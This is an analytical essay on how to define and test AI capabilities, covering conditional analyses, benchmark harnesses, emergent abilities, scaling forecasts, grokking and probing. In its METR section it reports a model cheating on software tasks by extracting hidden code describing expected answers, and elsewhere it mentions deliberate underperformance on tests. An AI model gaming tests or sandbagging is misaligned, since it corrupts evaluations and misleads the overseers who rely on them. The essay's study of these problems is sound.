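Harding and Sharadin think it would be fair to say that Kevin could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase, or used a shortcut that was right about all of them. His success would be a coincidence only if it could fail for some vase. By this standard, the box with the complete table can add numbers up to 99, even if the table's contents got there by accident. The box would fail if "adding" were defined to require carrying from one column to the next. Harding and Sharadin allow such definitions, since the tester can apply her standard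 of success to a model's internal states as well as its outputs.

### One success and many failures

The definition requires only that the conditional hold under *some* background conditions. A tester who finds one suitable set of conditions therefore has good evidence that the model has the ability, even if it failed under all the others. To show that the model lacks the ability, she would have to rule out every set of conditions, and no finite number of failures does that.

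Suppose a model fails all of 300 randomly chosen queries under one prompting strategy. Its success rate under that strategy is probably below 1 per cent, because a model with a success rate of exactly 1 per cent would fail all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time. But this figure doesn't apply to other strategies. Failures under many different strategies are better evidence that the model can't do the task, especially if the tester has tried the kinds of change that usually help, though they are never conclusive.

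Success doesn't give certainty either, because the tester has sampled only some of the queries and the model may have memorised the answers. But she needs to establish an ability under only one set of conditions.

Researchers can sometimes show that a system can't do something by looking at how it works. No prompt will make UNIFORM add, for example, because it ignores prompts. More generally, Liu (2026) proves in *LLM Capability Limits* that if two equally common situations look identical to a system but require opposite answers, the system can be right at most half the time. In one of Liu's examples, the right answer depends on two binary digits, and the system receives only one. More reasoning doesn't help, but a tool that reveals the other digit does. So even this kind of proof depends on assumptions about what the background conditions supply.

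*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating one failed item as a missing capability, because the cause may be ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the answer. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) looks for the cause by supplying the correct results of earlier steps. For example, if a model fails to add two numbers in a photograph, a tester can give it the numbers as text and see whether it succeeds. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test would also produce failures that don't show an inability.

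Results are harder to interpret when a model succeeds with one wording and fails with another. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "robustness strategy" for critics' inference from such fragile performance to the absence of a capability. Harding and Sharadin's account has conflicting implications for these cases. Its distinction between competence and performance suggests that one working prompt is enough to show the capability. But under its behavioural test, an output directed at addition shouldn't change when the tester replaces "+" with "plus". Avoiding the conflict requires a test that allows for some rewordings making the task harder to recognise without changing it, and the tester has to judge which rewordings do this.

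*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a stricter definition, on which a model has a capability only if its average performance over a range of queries and prompts is well above a baseline and survives minor changes in wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also requires the chance of success to pass a threshold, to exclude lucky guesses. Both definitions exclude UNIFORM without using the idea of trying. But an average depends on which prompts go into it. If a model adds perfectly with one prompt in ten and never with the others, its average is 10 per cent, but the one prompt may be enough on Harding and Sharadin's definition.

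### A model that never attempts the task

Developers often train language models further on people's preferences between outputs, partly so that the models decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think this usually affects how often a model tries to do something, not whether it would succeed if it tried. They note that the training changes the parameters relatively little and that the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original behaviour. They also think that if a little fine-tuning brings out a capability, that is indirect evidence that the model already had it.

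Harding and Sharadin then imagine training that works perfectly, so that a model never attempts to produce hate speech under any conditions. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case their definition implies that it has the ability, even though it seems natural to say that the training has removed it. This is the Chisholm–Lehrer objection again, with a model in place of the man who can't bring himself to take a piece of red candy. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure the conditional has a definite truth value here, because their notion of trying is so thin.

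A related difficulty is that none of UNIFORM's outputs are directed at addition. If "whenever it tries, it succeeds" is true of anything that never tries, UNIFORM satisfies the definition for addition and for every other task. The definition therefore has to require at least some attempts. Harding and Sharadin caution that a tester should trust the result less when she has thrown away most of the outputs, but this advice is about evidence and doesn't fix the definition.

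They mention that the definition could be amended by borrowing Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan's requirement that the action be practically available. For a language model, they suggest measuring availability by the total probability of the outputs that would count as performing the action. A perfectly trained model would give the harmful outputs almost no probability, so the amended definition would imply that it lacks the ability to produce them. UNIFORM would also lack nearly every ability, because it spreads its probability so thinly.

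This amendment seems to give the right answers, but it makes what a model can do depend partly on what it is likely to do, which the distinction between competence and performance was supposed to avoid. A tester can limit this problem by looking at the conditions under which the model is most likely to make the attempt. Kittle would object, as he does in the case of people, that the amendment assumes what it should explain.

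### One model and two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9 per cent on the same games with another. With the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI, also saved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations.

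The gap between the two best scores isn't explained by their different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the first harness and 98.6 per cent in the second. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness, 34 points above its best result in the first.

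If the harness is a background condition, then on the conditional analysis we should judge the model by its performance in the best one. By that standard, Astra can play these games, and the 62.7 per cent shows that the standard harness makes this ability harder to display. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a plausible explanation from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded that model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to keep working out the game afresh. With its reasoning saved and its history condensed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. A chess player who forgot her plans after every move would also play worse than her understanding of the game allowed.

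One could instead count the harness as part of the system. Harding and Sharadin say that sufficiently complex scaffolding makes a new model, and Liu argues that new memory channels can change what a system is capable of, rather than just helping it use the capabilities it has. On that view, the two scores belong to different systems and don't conflict. However, the saved reasoning came from Astra, and ARC Prize says that the standard harness already provides all the information needed to solve each game. Both points favour the view that the second harness gave Astra a better opportunity rather than a new capability. The case is different with a third harness, in which Astra could write and run its own code, and ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

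ARC Prize still has a reason to report the lower score. It thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down, which is harder. The standard harness also treats all developers' models alike. Harding and Sharadin would object that the same conditions can hinder one model more than another, and they recommend comparing each model at its best. Neither policy justifies the comparison TNW says it published, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent in the standard harness, because Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness.

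### Three answers about one model

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is how long people would need for tasks the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

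METR's estimate of the time horizon depends on how it treats these attempts. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if they count as failures, over 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours if METR discards them.

The conditional analysis favours discarding runs in which the model extracts the expected answer, because its output is best explained as directed at passing the test rather than solving the problem. This doesn't show that the model couldn't have solved the problem honestly. But Harding and Sharadin's warning about discarded outputs applies fully here. Discarding the runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

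Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheats could also bias the result. If Sol cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, discarding those attempts removes likely failures and makes the estimate too high. Counting them as failures makes the estimate too low if Sol sometimes cheats on tasks it could have solved. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could try clearer instructions, which might leave fewer attempts to discard.

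The figure of over 270 hours counts these attempts as successes, which would be correct if the task were to get the test to report success by any means. Finding a flaw in a test takes skill, but METR's tasks came with constraints, and Sol broke them. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's software and research capabilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

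## Abilities called emergent because nobody predicted them

Long-term trends across models, such as the one METR relied on for Sol, are a poor guide to abilities that seem to appear suddenly as developers build larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". It concludes that extrapolating from smaller models' performance is not enough to predict such an ability.

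One example is arithmetic. The smaller versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, but the version with 13 billion parameters did much better. Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one worked example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general kind with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

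The definition compares different models. Developers trained each size of GPT-3 separately, so the 13-billion-parameter version didn't grow out of a smaller one. Saying that an ability emerged therefore describes a series of models. It doesn't imply that any of the smaller models had a latent capability or later acquired a new one.

The conclusion about prediction doesn't quite follow from the definition either. Suppose four sisters try in order of height, shortest first, to reach a jar on a high shelf, and only the tallest can. By analogy, her ability is emergent because the shorter sisters lack it. Someone who knows only that the first three failed has no reason to expect the fourth to succeed, but someone who measured that they missed by 15, 10 and 5 centimetres could have predicted it.

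"Emergent" can mean that an ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, which is a fact about the models. It can also mean that nobody predicted the ability, which depends partly on what people measured and how they extrapolated. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) includes the second meaning, since it names sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining properties of emergent abilities. It argues that many claimed cases result from the researchers' choice of measure.

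### When every fragment has to be right

Suppose a language model's answer has five fragments, and the model gets each one right independently with probability *p*. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*⁵, while the average number of wrong fragments is 5(1 − *p*).

| Chance that each fragment is right | Average number wrong out of five | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
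| 0.2 | 4 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

Between the second row and the third, the chances for each fragment and for the whole answer both rise by 0.3. Between the third row and the fourth, the chance for each fragment rises by only 0.15, but the chance for the whole answer rises by almost 0.45. A researcher who gives credit only for complete answers will therefore see almost no successes at first and then a steep climb. She may see none at all from the weakest model, which has a 0.0003 chance of giving a complete answer and will most likely fail every question on a 300-question test.

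Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the chances aren't really independent, but they found that GPT-3 models behaved roughly as this calculation suggests. They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they counted only completely correct answers, performance on the longer answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. When they rescored the same outputs by how many fragments someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, performance improved smoothly. On a larger set of problems, even the smallest model got more answers completely right than it would have by chance.

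Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Signs of emergence appeared under at most five of its 39 preferred metrics, and two metrics accounted for over 92 per cent of the cases on a list that Wei had compiled. One gives credit only if the output matches the right answer exactly, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. The 92 per cent would be weaker evidence that the metrics cause the jumps if these two also supplied most of BIG-Bench's scores. A better test is to change the metric and keep the model and task the same. When they did this with Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared.

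Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. Small networks trained to reconstruct photographs improved steadily with size when measured by average error. When the researchers instead counted the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

### What the smoother score leaves open

In an article from HAI, Stanford's AI institute, Schaeffer says, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it says that language models may still have real ones.

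Even where the metric explains the jump, the larger models can do something that the smaller ones can't. Similarly, measuring the sisters makes the tallest one's success unsurprising, but the others still can't reach the jar. A person who needs the right total has little use for a model that gets one digit in five wrong. Scoring a model by how many corrections its answer needs, rather than by whether the whole answer is right, tests a different ability, as with Harding and Sharadin's success conditions.

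The smooth curve also doesn't show how the models get their answers. Larger models might store more of an addition table or carry more reliably, and either could produce the same curve. The models also might not improve smoothly on each kind of problem. If a hundred kinds of problem each went from impossible to easy at a different model size, the average would still rise gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis of this sort, that networks learn language as many discrete subtasks, and say it deserves more study.

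Wei and colleagues had already considered the role of the metric. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models gave the right answers higher probability, even at sizes where their scores were still near chance. They noted that this improvement didn't let anyone predict the size at which the scores would rise. Some of the researchers who made the objection about metrics later helped explain why it didn't.

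A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and each wrong option 0.01, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 0.04 but one of the wrong options 0.05, so it answers incorrectly despite giving the right option twice the probability. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied this effect in five families of models. On one science test, the log probability of the right answer correlated strongly (above 0.75) with the amount of computation used in training for about 90 per cent of questions. After they adjusted the probabilities to compare the right answer only with the other options, this was true of about 40 per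 cent. Smoother metrics didn't restore the correlation, so a forecaster also has to predict the probabilities that models will give to the wrong answers.

### Plotting ability against loss

Model size may be the wrong thing to plot performance against, since a small model that trains for longer can outperform a large one. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the text in its main training run. It is the average, over all fragments of the text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave each fragment. A loss of 2.2 means that the model typically gave the correct next fragment a probability of about 11 per cent (e⁻²·²).

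Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models, including versions saved partway through training, on twelve sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four (two of school mathematics problems and two of examination questions), scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose.

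The jump on the examination questions remained under smoother metrics. One of these was the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives the options and the correct values of 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, so a lower score is better. The score did fall before the loss reached 2.2, but Du and colleagues found that it got no better than 0.75, which is what a model scores by giving four options equal probability. A model that puts all its probability on one of the four at random averages 1.5, so it can halve its score by spreading its probability evenly, without getting better at identifying the right answer. The same effect may explain part of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found in LaMDA, where they also used the Brier score.

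Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) gives this approach some support. In its experiments, models of different sizes became able to recall and continue earlier sequences at about the same loss, although the "tiny" model gained one of these abilities slightly sooner. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models past it. If nobody had yet trained a model with a loss below 2.2, they could not have predicted the threshold from scores that were all at chance. Losses also aren't comparable between models trained on different text.

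Training also involves chance, because each run starts from random numbers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares runs that differ only in those numbers. Among models trained to add, the results fell into two clusters, with few in between, even on a continuous metric. According to the paper, a change in scale gradually shifts the share of runs that end up in each cluster. Since developers usually train only one large model of each size, the size at which an ability first appears in a published series may be partly due to chance.

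### Forecasting from models that fail

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict a jump in performance using only models that hadn't made it. They fine-tuned small models on examples of a task and found that these models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that had only a few examples in their prompts. A higher loss means a weaker model, and the more examples they used for fine-tuning, the weaker a model could be and still beat chance.

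They described each curve as flat up to a bend and straight after it:

performance = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.

Here *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *E* is the loss at the bend, *B* is the score before it, and *A* is the slope after it. If *E* is 2.0, a model with a loss of 2.1 scores *B*, and one with a loss of 1.9 scores *B* + 0.1*A*. The bend moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*, according to

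*E* = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*,

where *k*, α and *C* are numbers that they fitted to the results. They then followed this second curve down from hundreds or thousands of examples to the handful that fit in a prompt. The value of *E* there was their forecast of where models would begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

To test the method, they forecast when models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would succeed, using versions of the 3-billion-parameter model OpenLLaMA saved at different points in its training. They counted a forecast as correct if it was within 0.1 of the true bend, a difference of about 10 per cent in the typical probability of the next fragment. All four forecasts met this standard. However, they found the "true" bend by fitting the first equation to the results of all the models. Fitting that equation to an ability that appeared gradually would also produce a bend.

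Snell and colleagues then removed the stronger versions of the small model to see how early a forecast could succeed. For examination questions, the method worked with models that had used 4.3 times less computation in training than the first model to succeed at the task. The figure was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions. Earlier forecasts failed, some badly. One mathematics forecast narrowly missed even though an earlier one was correct. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecasts from models with 1,000 times less computation, but those were for tasks on which the smaller models had already begun to improve.

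Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they couldn't check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in a difficult programming test. The researchers used their method to predict that a model trained on the same data would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out a capability it already has.

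### Forecasting since 2024

Later work has made general claims of predictability harder to accept. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that performance followed a simple trend with loss on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, it rose suddenly, fell, went up and down, or showed no clear pattern. The trend could also depend on the set-up: performance on common-sense questions improved steadily in one project but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices. Some failures had simple causes. One test showed no trend in a project whose models all had similar losses, but showed one in a project with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods may solve these problems.

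*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) claims, more optimistically, that a simple law relates benchmark accuracy directly to the amount of computation used in training. The two results needn't conflict, because a law that holds for one developer's models and tests can fail when either changes. Even an accurate forecast may be discouraging. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), accuracy at predicting the results of long-term social studies varies linearly with loss, but gaining another 5 per cent would take over 1,000 times as much computation.

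Other researchers have changed the inputs to their forecasts or the quantity they forecast. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) forecasts from models' scores on standard benchmarks instead of their size, which lets it combine data on models from many developers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance developers can reach with a given amount of computation rather than the average, because similar models differ widely after further training. The best performance seems closer to what a tester wants to know about capability, since an average includes models whose developers never brought out what they could do.

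### After somebody makes the forecast

Even if someone can now forecast an ability reliably, it is still emergent on Wei and colleagues' definition, because smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. There may also still be no way to predict it *by extrapolating smaller models' scores*. Snell and colleagues' method gets its information from other models, which they made by fine-tuning, and the flat part of the curve is no more informative than before.

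But if "emergent" means that nobody can predict the ability by any method, the ability stops being emergent when someone finds a method that works, even if the model hasn't changed. The 13-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA had the same parameters before and after Snell and colleagues published their forecasts. Whether an ability is emergent in this sense therefore depends on what people know.

PaLM could compare the meanings of words whether or not anyone had expected it to. This is consistent with a predictive account based on what PaLM would do under stated conditions, which an observer could find out by testing the model.

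Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the debates about metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. He holds that an ability such as recognising cats is emergent because it belongs to the whole network and not to any one neuron or layer. This makes emergence a fact about how the system is organised and largely separates it from surprise. For example, the circuit box can add numbers up to 99 although none of its gates can, and an engineer can predict this from the wiring diagram. Havlík distinguishes networks from such cases by how hard it is to work out the behaviour of the whole from its parts. That again raises the question of who is working it out, because an ideal predictor could calculate the result of a training run from the data, the procedure and the starting numbers.

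One could avoid this by calling an ability emergent only if no method can forecast it with much less computation than it takes to train the model. Whether such a method exists doesn't depend on whether anyone has found it. But failing to find one isn't enough to show that none exists, and Snell and colleagues' forecast for examination questions came from a model trained with less than a quarter of the computation used to train the model being forecast, not counting fine-tuning.

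## Capabilities found inside a network before it displays them

Besides forecasting an ability from smaller models, researchers can also save copies of a single network during training and study how each copy works inside. If an early copy contains the mechanism for a task it still gets wrong, the network seems to have had a latent capability. Two groups have reported this, one in a network that adds and one in networks that draw pictures. In both cases, it isn't obvious whether the early network had the whole capability or only part of it.

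### Addition on a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113, which is like adding on a dial with 113 marks, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 60 plus 70 is 130, which is once round the dial and 17 marks further, so the answer is 17. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. An *epoch* is one pass through the training pairs.

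The network soon got every training pair right but kept failing on unseen pairs for thousands of epochs. Around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*, which another group first reported in 2022.

By studying the finished network's parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. It represents each number as an angle on a dial and combines the two angles with rules from school trigonometry, such as

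cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

It then scores each possible answer *c* by, in effect, turning the dial back by *c* and checking how close the pointer comes to the top:

score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/113.

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only if *c* is the right answer. The dial's *frequency*, *k*, is the whole number of marks the pointer moves for each unit.

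The network needs more than one dial because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one on a single dial. On the dial with *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 leaves the pointer 112 marks round, one short of a full turn, and scores 0.998. But on the dial with *k* = 35, the same answer leaves the pointer almost at the bottom and scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores from five dials, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and only the right answer scores well on all of them.

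To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except these five key frequencies from the network's scores. Its loss, which is low when it gives the right answers high probability, fell by 70 per cent. They also removed the ten patterns of internal activity that carry the cosines and sines for the five frequencies. The loss then rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. Networks from four other training runs used the same method with different frequencies.

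### The dials before the answers

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could look for it in earlier copies of the network. Their *restricted loss* measures a copy's error when its scores contain only the key frequencies, so it should be low if the dials work. Their *excluded loss* measures the copy's error on the training pairs *without* those frequencies, so it should be low if the copy has simply memorised the pairs and high if it relies on the dials.

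| Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Nanda and colleagues call these phases memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. During memorisation, the network stores the training pairs. During circuit formation, it comes to rely on the dials even for stored pairs, but it still fails on unseen ones. The training procedure includes *weight decay*, which keeps shrinking the parameters, and the dials need less total weight than thousands of stored answers. During cleanup, weight decay removes the stored answers, which had been interfering with the dials, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps. When the researchers trained a network without weight decay, it never learned to add unseen pairs, and its excluded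 loss didn't rise either. Unlike the jumps that a strict metric creates, this one also appears in the loss, which reflects partial progress.

The researchers knew which five frequencies to look for only because they had studied the finished network, so someone with just the copy from epoch 5,000 would not have known. They describe a version of the excluded loss that avoids this problem by removing each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and recording the worst damage, and they say it gives broadly similar curves. Even so, they can't predict when the jump will come. The measures also suit only this task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a measure that tracks progress well in modular addition is not the right one for modular multiplication.

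### The whole ability or a part of it

The restricted loss falls gradually, so the mechanism didn't appear at any one moment. Early in circuit formation, the network had at most a weak version of it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up study, reports that the components responsible for grokking arise before the sudden improvement, a more cautious claim than saying the ability itself does. It is harder to tell whether the mechanism was already complete at about epoch 9,000, with only the stored answers hiding it.

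Nanda and colleagues think that the network learns to generalise before it removes the noise, because filtering its scores improves its accuracy before the jump. But the filter may do some of the generalising. It arranges the network's scores for all 12,769 pairs in a grid and keeps only the waves across the grid that match the key frequencies. The filtered answer to one pair therefore draws on the network's scores for other pairs, including the ones it has memorised. The filter can't do all of the generalising, since the loss after filtering is still high at epoch 1,400, when the network has already memorised the training pairs. Still, the filtered accuracy doesn't show exactly how much the network could do by itself.

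A better test would filter the internal activity each time the network processes a single pair, so that the network couldn't use information from other pairs. Nanda and colleagues did this with the finished network, and its loss halved. If the copy from epoch 9,000 also got nearly all unseen pairs right with this filtering, it would have had the whole mechanism, while getting only some right would mean it had part of it.

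Even if it passed, people could disagree about whether the copy could add unseen pairs. The stored answers would be a mask inside the network, like the built-in protection in the glass that Lewis and Choi disagreed about. Harding and Sharadin's definition seems to imply that the copy couldn't add them. Under that definition a tester can vary the prompt, but this network accepts only 12,769 prompts and gets most of the unseen ones wrong. The tester could treat the filter as part of the procedure that turns scores into answers, which Harding and Sharadin count as a background condition. But she would then need a reason not to build an adding circuit into that procedure too.

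### Small blue circles

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, looked for hidden abilities in *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. They trained a small model on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. Each prompt was a short list of numbers giving the circle's colour and size. They asked for a small blue circle, a combination missing from the training pictures, and used a separate classifier to judge the results.

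At first, the model drew something close to a combination it had seen. In some of the five training runs, ordinary prompts produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 steps, while in the others they never did. But two methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. One was *overprompting*, which exaggerates the colour in the prompt. The ordinary prompt asked for a dull blue, with red, green and blue at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and the researchers tried shades as strong as 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95. The other changed the model's internal version of the prompt by adding some of the pattern for blue and subtracting some of the pattern for large.

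The comparison favours overprompting somewhat, because its score is the best result from five shades, one of which is the ordinary prompt. But this advantage doesn't explain why all five shades failed earlier in training, or why overprompting worked in runs where the ordinary prompt never did.

Park and colleagues found something similar with a model trained on photographs of celebrities. The photographs showed men with and without hats, but women only without hats. The researchers then asked the model for women with hats. Changing its internal state began to produce these images at around 500,000 training steps, while ordinary prompts still failed after two million.

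Whether the model had the whole capability at 6,000 steps depends partly on how the capability is defined. Park and colleagues say that a model can alter a concept, such as colour, if there is any way to get it to produce the new combination. By this definition, the model already had the whole capability. If the capability is defined as drawing what an ordinary prompt asks for, the model had only part of it, because it hadn't yet learned to connect such prompts with the internal states that produce the right picture.

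One test separates the part of the model that reads the prompt from the part that draws. The researchers took the part that converts prompts into internal signals from the end of training and put it into earlier copies of the model. In some runs, this let the model draw small blue circles from ordinary prompts at about the stage of training when the other methods began to work, so the part that draws was ready before the part that reads the prompt. In other runs, the transplant didn't help. Even where it worked, it can't show that the earlier copy had the whole ability, because the transplanted part contains what the model learned later.

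Overprompting is better evidence because it leaves the model unchanged. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model needs only one prompting strategy that works reliably to count as having a capability. However, a model that always made small circles less blue than requested could also pass this test, if a strong request for blue produced a circle just blue enough for the classifier. A tester could check for this by applying one rule for exaggerating colours to many shades and sizes. If every circle came out in the intended shade, the model would only have needed an unusual prompt, but if the rule worked for just one shade of blue, the model would have had only part of the ability.

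Park and colleagues contrast their results with grokking, where the mechanism inside the adding network developed gradually. Their own internal tests began to succeed suddenly. They conclude that before the tests succeeded, no way of prompting the model could have produced the new combination. This conclusion is too strong, because they tried only a few ways, and another might have worked sooner.

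### Probes that work out the answer

These researchers could design precise tests because the tasks were simple. With larger networks, researchers often use a probe, a small model trained to predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. If a probe can use that activity to classify words as nouns or verbs, the network seems to represent parts of speech.

However, a strong enough probe may compute the answer itself. Suppose an engineer takes the box with the complete table and attaches a probe to the wires that carry 47 and 38 from the keypad. If the probe contains an adding circuit, it will output 85 before the box has looked anything up. The engineer would be wrong to conclude that the sum was already in the box.

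Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this problem. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the internal activity of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a *control task*, in which each word was randomly given a tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tag 12. ELMo's training contained no information about these tags, so a probe could learn them only by memorising which tag went with which word.

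Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its *selectivity*. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activity, scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe was slightly more accurate, but it could learn almost anything, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. When they cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on parts of speech barely changed, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

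*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. A probe can therefore be bad at the control task but still good at learning real grammar for itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

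Researchers still use the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property, and low selectivity as inconclusive. The first claim is too strong if the 2020 criticism is right. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the controls to a different risk. It trains probes on internal states from the reasoning a model writes before answering, to predict which states will succeed when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early a state comes. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position and trains control probes on the result. All 50 real probes reported in its main text beat their controls, so they detect more than position.

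### An encrypted message

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a more general account of what a probe measures. They define information relative to a *predictive family*, the set of predictors that an observer can use. To find the usable information that *X* carries about *Y*, one takes the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family achieves without seeing *X*, and subtracts the lowest average loss that any achieves after seeing it:

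usable information from *X* to *Y* = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*).

Suppose an army is equally likely to attack at dawn or dusk, and a spy intercepts the encrypted order. Without the order, her best prediction gives each time a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. If the family of predictors she can use includes one that breaks the cipher, reading the order reduces her loss to zero, so the order carries 1 bit of usable information. Otherwise, her loss stays at 1 bit and the order carries no usable information.

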